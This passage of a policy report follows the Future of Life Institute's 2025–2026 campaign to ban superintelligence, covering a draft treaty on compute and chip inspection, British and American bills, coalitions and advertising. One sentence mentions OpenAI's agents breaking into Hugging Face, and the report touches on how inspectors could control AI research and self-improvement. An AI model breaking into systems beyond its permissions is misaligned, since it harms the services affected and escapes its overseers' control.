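Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, took FLI's statement as the starting point for a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out what such a prohibition could look like in practice. Because nobody can measure superintelligence in advance, the treaty would regulate the computation, chips and research that produce it.

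Their agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, and GPT-4 about 21 times by Epoch AI's estimate. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Enforcing the prohibition would therefore set a far stricter limit than the 2023 pause, even though the prohibition sounds narrower because it concerns only a hypothetical technology.

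Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and because better methods let developers get more from the same computation each year. Because methods keep improving, they would also restrict research on training methods and on anything else that could defeat the inspectors. This is the most intrusive part of the plan. Governments have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but AI research would be harder to restrict because much of it happens on ordinary computers and its results can be a few pages of mathematics.

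The inspectors would mainly watch the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors, and only a few companies make them, so governments could track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing ones, using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that could show whether they were training a new model or running an old one.

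The plan's drafters openly acknowledge that people would forgo useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the powers involved could help an authoritarian government. They think a roughly 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, justifies these downsides, and they note that the nuclear industry guards against far less likely and far smaller disasters. A reader who puts the risk at one in a million would reject the plan, so the case for the controls depends mostly on the size of the risk.

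American opponents most often cite China as their objection, and Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore put both countries in charge of the agreement from the start and let each independently verify the other's compliance. They admit that the United States would give up its lead and that there is no political will for such an agreement.

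ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, offers a different answer in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a column for the British broadcaster LBC. He proposes a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and use "credible deterrence", along with the West's control over chips, to stop others from building it. His plan could start without Beijing's consent. But a government that expected rivals to use their control over chips against it would have more reason to make its own chips in secret, and inspectors would have fewer sales records to follow.

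### ControlAI and the British bill

In December 2025, less than two months after FLI launched the statement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel called for the regulation of superintelligence in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence at the request of Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). British politicians were therefore discussing a moratorium about six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

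On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a brief case for a new law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the group wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do, not by comparison with human ability. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that it covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security by rendering the authorities ineffective. A system that was extremely good at hacking but mediocre at everything else could fit that description without meeting FLI's definition. The bill would also let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", so they could act before a forbidden system exists.

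*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it, though it was exploring narrower measures. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. ControlAI published their letter, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November and is not known to have advanced since. Private members' bills rarely become law without government backing.

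Burnham took up part of the concern on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept, which include independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents but not a prohibition.

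### The Sanders and Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a proposal in early September and introduced it on 23 and 24 September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules. For some violations, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, a "corporate death penalty".

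Like FLI, the sponsors had trouble defining superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could have argued that this included chatbots already on sale. The bill's announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity.

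They defined the pause with a measure that is easier to check. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Sanders and Casar combined versions of FLI's 2023 and 2025 demands. But both their ban and the British one omit FLI's two conditions for ending the prohibition, that scientists and the public be satisfied.

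The imagined run of 10²⁶ operations would fare differently under each text:

| Text | Main limit | What would happen to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | The company waits at least six months |
| FLI's statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Depends on what "development" covers |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, at 100 times the limit |
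| Sobel's bill | Systems able to disable British authorities | Allowed unless the government restricts it as a precursor |
| Sanders and Casar's House bill | 10²⁵ operations during the pause | Barred until the new department has its rules |

Both American bills are still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless their sponsors reintroduce them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the proposal unlikely to succeed. It also reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

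### FLI's share in the bills

ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report on both bills. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London. But the Time article it quoted as proof said only that the group had been consulted.

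FLI's connections are less direct. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) includes a photograph of Sanders speaking in Washington on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, an FLI project, but he had already published his proposal by then. Russell, FLI's longtime ally, spoke at an event in Westminster the day before Sobel introduced his bill. The FLI director Jaan Tallinn also supports ControlAI, according to a Wired report that RedState quotes. This shared backer makes the two groups' agreement less surprising but doesn't show that FLI directed ControlAI's work.

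No sponsor appears to have cited FLI's statement when presenting either bill. Sanders's office gave the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as its reason, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The best evidence of a link is an LBC column by Miotti, whose group wrote the British bill. He cited the October 2025 letter, and the signatures of Bannon, Mullen and Rice in particular, as proof of growing momentum for a ban, but didn't mention that FLI had organised it. FLI's list gave him a quick way to show that a ban had support on both the right and the left, which is how common knowledge is supposed to work. The list probably made the bills easier to defend, but the incidents better explain their timing.

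### The United Nations and the White House

World leaders discussed the control of AI at the UN General Assembly in the same week as the American bills. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration on 21 September that AI must remain under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

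FLI responded with its own demands. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, and bar companies from the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. It also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. It did not explicitly call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Targeting recursive self-improvement instead avoids part of the problem with "development", because an inspector can check whether AI agents or people are running a company's research but can't inspect a system that doesn't exist yet.

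On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. The companies agreed to supervise their work through internal controls and outside auditors, which do not determine whether they may build superintelligence. A White House team called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

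### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original backers of the House bill, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". But the party doesn't have enough seats to pass a ban on its own. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, its supporters would need 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

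The three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered the serious contenders in December would regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the only one with a Republican backer. It would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which could in effect forbid fully automated research.

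That comes close to the halt on recursive self-improvement that FLI requested in September, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The government's existing AI testing centre, which would apply those limits, has an annual budget of about $10 million, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

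## Coalitions, advertising and mass campaigning

Banning superintelligence requires votes from members of Congress who have no special reason to care what computer scientists think, so FLI spent much of 2026 trying to reach them through their constituents. It bought television advertising, drew up a declaration with unions and churches, and held a one-day assembly in Washington. It had done much less of this in the campaign against autonomous weapons, where Stop Killer Robots organised the coalition.

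### Alongside Stop Killer Robots

Pakistan, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See, Cuba and Ghana had called for a ban on autonomous weapons before FLI released its first letter on the subject in July 2015. Stop Killer Robots therefore already had support from some governments, and FLI could add support from AI researchers. The two groups shared events. The coalition showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in 2017, and in 2021 FLI announced a panel at which the coalition's speakers would join Tegmark and Russell. But FLI issued its letter, pledge and guide for diplomats under its own name, and the coalition made its appeal before the November 2026 conference with Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International.

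Disarmament groups usually argue from harm that a weapon has already done. Campaigners against landmines, for example, could introduce diplomats to people who had lost a leg. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no survivors to introduce in 2017, so scientists filled part of the gap by explaining what engineers would soon be able to build. Other experts can dispute such forecasts, as Paul Scharre did with *Slaughterbots*, but diplomats don't need a forecast to decide whether machines should make the decision to kill.

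FLI and the humanitarian groups also stressed different objections, with FLI focusing on mass killing and the humanitarian groups on human dignity. FLI had adopted the moral argument too by 2021, but it still emphasises large-scale danger. Its *Communications* page describes its educational work as covering "certain narrow classes of AI-powered weapons" that can "harm national security and destabilize civilization". At the 2026 talks, Stop Killer Robots asked for meaningful human judgment and control over increasingly autonomous systems, which would cover much more than a narrow class.

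A defence ministry can accept a national security argument without admitting that its own weapons are immoral. The moral argument seems to appeal more to the public. In a 2018 Ipsos survey in 26 countries, 61 percent of adults opposed the use of autonomous weapons. Two-thirds of those opponents gave a moral reason, that no machine should have permission to kill, and more than half cited a lack of accountability. Neither argument has persuaded Russia or the United States to accept a treaty.

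As drones spread in wars, FLI and Stop Killer Robots had less reason to disagree about whether the danger lay in the future. In September 2026 FLI took the title of its newsletter, *Dangerously close*, from a warning by the UN and the Red Cross about "crossing a moral red line". Stop Killer Robots had used that language for years.

The weapons coalition did not join FLI's campaign on frontier AI. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the logos of 42 organisations, but not those of Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch or Amnesty. These groups had no obvious reason to join, since Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition with one demand, while most of the declaration's backers are American and many of the declaration's principles concern commercial products. The Holy See is the closest to an ally in both campaigns. It backed a weapons ban in 2014, and in autumn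 2026 FLI reported in its newsletter that it had visited Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical was about AI.

### Why FLI wanted different allies

When Tegmark launched the superintelligence statement, he said that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". Computer scientists who wanted a pause had been arguing with others who found talk of extinction absurd, which gave legislators who couldn't judge between them an excuse to wait. A teachers' union can't settle the technical argument either, but it can tell a senator what a group of voters wants.

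FLI also needed Republican support. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* noted in October 2025 that people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the Trump administration, and said Steve Bannon's signature on the statement might be a sign of growing unease on the populist right. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* highlighted another signer, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, one of Trump's earliest supporters.

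In January 2026 FLI invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. According to a Verge report reposted by thevergetoday, the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives. The secrecy probably helped attendance, because union officials and Bannon's allies might have stayed at home if they had seen each other on a guest list.

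The declaration came out on 4 March. Hardin (2026) reports in FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, that the partners wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. FLI proposed at least some of the early wording, since its working document for the meeting, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, contains a "Draft Preamble by FLI". The draft set out the theme of the rest of the year's campaign, a "race to replace" people that threatens jobs, childhood, family and faith.

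FLI counts 33 principles in the final text, while AFP counted 34 in a report that TAG24 published as *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The principles fall into five groups: human control over AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of human experience, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies.

Some principles are specific enough to become law. They would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for certain serious harms.

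About half of the 42 organisations, including ControlAI and Pause AI, work mainly on AI or technology, so they would probably have supported FLI anyway. The list's value comes from the others, which include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO labour federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the declaration as individuals.

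The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported its declaration with a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) explains that respondents saw pairs of opposing statements. 83 percent agreed with the most popular principle, "Humanity must remain in control of AI", and 77 percent agreed with banning companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment to AI. The first result isn't much help to a legislator, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse that principle, and 22 countries adopted a declaration with much the same message in September without making binding commitments. The result on children is more useful because it concerns products that companies already sell.

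### The advertising

FLI's "Protect What's Human" advertising began on 9 February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement, put the cost at up to $8 million, more than FLI spent on all its media and outreach in 2025. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertising, according to the local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026). That is about 11 cents for each of the state's 11 million residents.

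The two main advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, and children reading and riding bikes. In "Hands", a narrator says that people have always had tools, but the tools never replaced the people who held them. The ad closes with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI". In "Wisdom", a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us" (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*).

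FLI's *Slaughterbots* showed viewers a weapon and its victims, then a professor who vouched for the danger. The advertisements show neither a dangerous machine nor an expert. They show what the audience stands to lose and leave it to imagine the threat, which avoids the difficulty of filming a superintelligence. The lines that Combs and Hardin quote do not mention superintelligence or extinction. FLI had evidently reached the same conclusion as the campaign researchers who advised talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

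In an interview with Cardinal & Pine, Anthony Aguirre explained the thinking behind the advertisements more bluntly than they do. He thought companies were designing AI as a "human replacement", both at work and as companions, therapists and lovers. He said they were promising investors smaller payrolls, and in his view nothing else could justify so much investment. He didn't expect the companies to restrain themselves. He considered the government "the only entity remaining" that could change course, but thought it would do so only if the public demanded it. He gave it "a year or two". His first request was modest by comparison, a system of outside safety testing before companies release AI products, like the testing of new medicines.

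FLI told AFP it had chosen states where AI was already affecting the economy. All five also elected a senator in November 2026, which may have been another reason. Hardin complained in the announcement that political committees funded by technology companies were spending heavily to elect candidates opposed to regulation, and that ordinary Americans' views were missing from the election debate. Several of the states were considering their own AI laws, while the White House was trying to prevent states from regulating AI.

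FLI said that large majorities in all five states already supported regulating AI when the campaign began. If so, the advertisements could do little to increase support, and their value would depend on whether they made people care enough to call a legislator or switch their vote. Neither the amount FLI spent nor its national poll ten days later measures that effect. A fair test would compare towns that received the advertisements with similar towns that didn't, before and after the campaign, and count calls to legislators as well as survey answers.

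### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Pro-Human Assembly met in Washington on 15 September 2026. FLI says it brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report, counted nearly 300 in the ballroom for Sanders's speech, and the New York Times put attendance at several hundred. FLI's total could include many who missed the main speeches, since people come and go at an all-day event, but the NPR figure comes from an outside observer.

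The list of speakers was wider than any that FLI had assembled for the weapons campaign. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears. What four of the speakers wanted, in their speeches or in interviews beforehand, shows how far apart they were:

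| Speaker | Demand |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, senator | A treaty with China to pause advanced AI, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Steve Bannon, former Trump adviser | Executive action to slow AI, no American chips for China, and no Chinese nationals in US laboratories |
| Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers | Politicians who treat safety as being as important as innovation |
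| Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot | Federal laws to protect children from AI and social media |

Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate the treaty with Xi Jinping at their summit the following week. Sanders told the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Bannon, who spoke next, thought Congress would take too long to pass anything. WYSO found little sign that the two agreed on how to regulate AI.

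Sanders and Bannon's disagreement about China goes beyond method. The treaty Sanders wanted would require each government to trust inspections of the other's laboratories, and would probably require some exchange of technical knowledge. Bannon wanted to end all exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge, which would make that treaty harder for Washington to get. Tegmark had played down Chinese competition in 2023, but FLI was now giving a platform to someone who considered it central.

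Garcia's priorities could also conflict with FLI's. She told Curi that she would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media. Congress often passes contested measures by combining them, so a parents' group may have to oppose a package that other coalition members want.

The assembly attracted politicians' attention. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, though the assembly was only one of several possible reasons, since OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves called for a slowdown the weekend before. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He had scheduled a vote that week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a response to voters' anger about AI that would protect households from rises in energy costs caused by data centres.

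### Florida and the courts

FLI's most direct work with a Republican government was in Florida. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a statewide form for residents to report harm from AI. Both were aimed at companion apps, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The form could eventually give FLI a public record of who was hurt and by which product, which its earlier campaigns lacked. The record would contain nothing about superintelligence, and voluntary reports can't show how common a harm is.

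FLI also turned to litigation, which can cost a company money even if Congress passes no law. Its September newsletter introduced Exhibit AI, a website that tracks lawsuits over harm from AI, and reported that Meta had settled a child safety case for $17 billion. Boards notice sums that large, but a settlement leaves the legal question open. Garcia, who brought the first American lawsuit against a chatbot company over a death, settled with Character.AI and Google, so no judge decided whether a company is liable when its chatbot contributes to a suicide.

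By early November FLI had also filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case, in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI for training models on the newspaper's articles. In 2023 DAIR had criticised the pause letter for ignoring the companies' use of other people's work, the subject of this lawsuit.

In a separate case, a coalition signed a brief defending the public's right to know what is in AI training data, against objections from xAI. 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know* lists David Atkinson of FLI among the signers, but in a personal capacity, so the brief can't be credited to FLI. Several other signers, including the Center for Humane Technology and the Heat Initiative, had backed the Pro-Human declaration.

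### Singling out Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic". Dario Amodei had signed the nonprofit's 2023 warning about extinction. The new statement said his company "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The National counted at least 80 signers, including Tegmark. Neither The National's report nor Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* names FLI as a signatory, but FLI's next newsletter covered the "backlash against Anthropic IPO".

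The signers mainly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. The company warns that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, but the signers argued that it is racing to build them first. They also accused it of weakening its safety promises and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Tegmark told potential investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones".

Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, and FLI's reviewers had already objected. Mint reports that Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a potential competitive advantage. Tegmark said that the company's leaders boasted of such an advantage "in private", but the filing is public. It supports his claim that Anthropic is pursuing self-improvement but weakens his suggestion that it is doing so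 secretly.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but it had answered similar criticism before. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that in October Amodei listed decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and entering a dispute with the Department of War. The blogger, often a critic of Anthropic, agreed that these losses were substantial. They are better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that it is not racing.

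FLI singled out Anthropic even though its own AI Safety Index ranks the company first. Anthropic leads with mediocre grades, so FLI can rank it first and still criticize it. Anthropic's reputation for caution may also reassure legislators and recruits in a way that xAI can't. But if the best-graded company attracts the harshest public attack, its competitors may conclude that they have little to gain from better grades. Amodei had also called for slower development two months earlier, and FLI would need his cooperation to achieve it.

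The signers included people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. Both can accept the phrase "self-serving regulation". Those who want strict laws can take it to mean that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, as the Center for AI Safety alleged, while those who want fewer laws can take it to mean that Anthropic uses regulation against smaller rivals. The statement got press coverage worldwide but came too late to have much influence on the share sale, which raised $81.3 billion.

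### The price of a broad alliance

In October 2025 FLI asked for a ban on superintelligence. Four months later it used advertisements to ask viewers to "regulate AI", a demand that legislators can satisfy in many ways. As an example of a solution, Weingarten told Curi about an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. The agreement may be good for students, but it would not delay the development of any model.

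FLI could reasonably answer that small laws lead to larger ones. A government that can test chatbots for their effects on teenagers has inspectors, legal powers and some experience of standing up to the companies, and it could use all of these to regulate more dangerous systems. Sanders and Casar also showed that some members of the alliance would support the full demand. But legislators might pass a popular law on chatbots or electricity bills and feel they have dealt with AI. Curi judged that it was "far from settled" whether the new alliances would lead to policy. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who spoke at the assembly, had lost a congressional primary that centred on AI safety, so public concern about AI does not reliably translate into votes.

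A broader alliance also gives FLI some protection against the charge of "doomerism", or exaggerating the danger of AI. AFP reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House describe FLI's work this way and say it would slow innovation and help China. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, dismissed existential risk in 2025, and the day before the assembly Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Officials can't easily dismiss a mother whose son has died, or call Bannon an enemy of the president's movement. Bannon told the assembly "We're not doomers", and FLI describes its campaign as "pro-human", not anti-technology.

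Critics could reply that FLI uses popular worries to recruit people for a cause they haven't heard much about. This criticism would be unfair to Tegmark, who talked about superintelligence when he presented the declaration to AFP. It is a fairer criticism of the advertisements, which showed carpenters and children. Viewers would not have learned from them that the sponsor wants to prohibit a whole line of research.

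The last difficulty is that FLI depends largely on one enormous gift from Vitalik Buterin, and it is hard to tell how much of the movement would survive without it. FLI has announced grants for groups that engage their members on AI, and it pays online creators to cover the subject. Transformer disclosed in its article on the superintelligence statement that FLI also funds its publisher. This funding does not make the teachers' or the evangelicals' concern insincere, and organisations of that size have money of their own. The best sign of independent support would be a union or church spending its own money on the campaign, or refusing to endorse a candidate it otherwise liked because of that candidate's position on AI.
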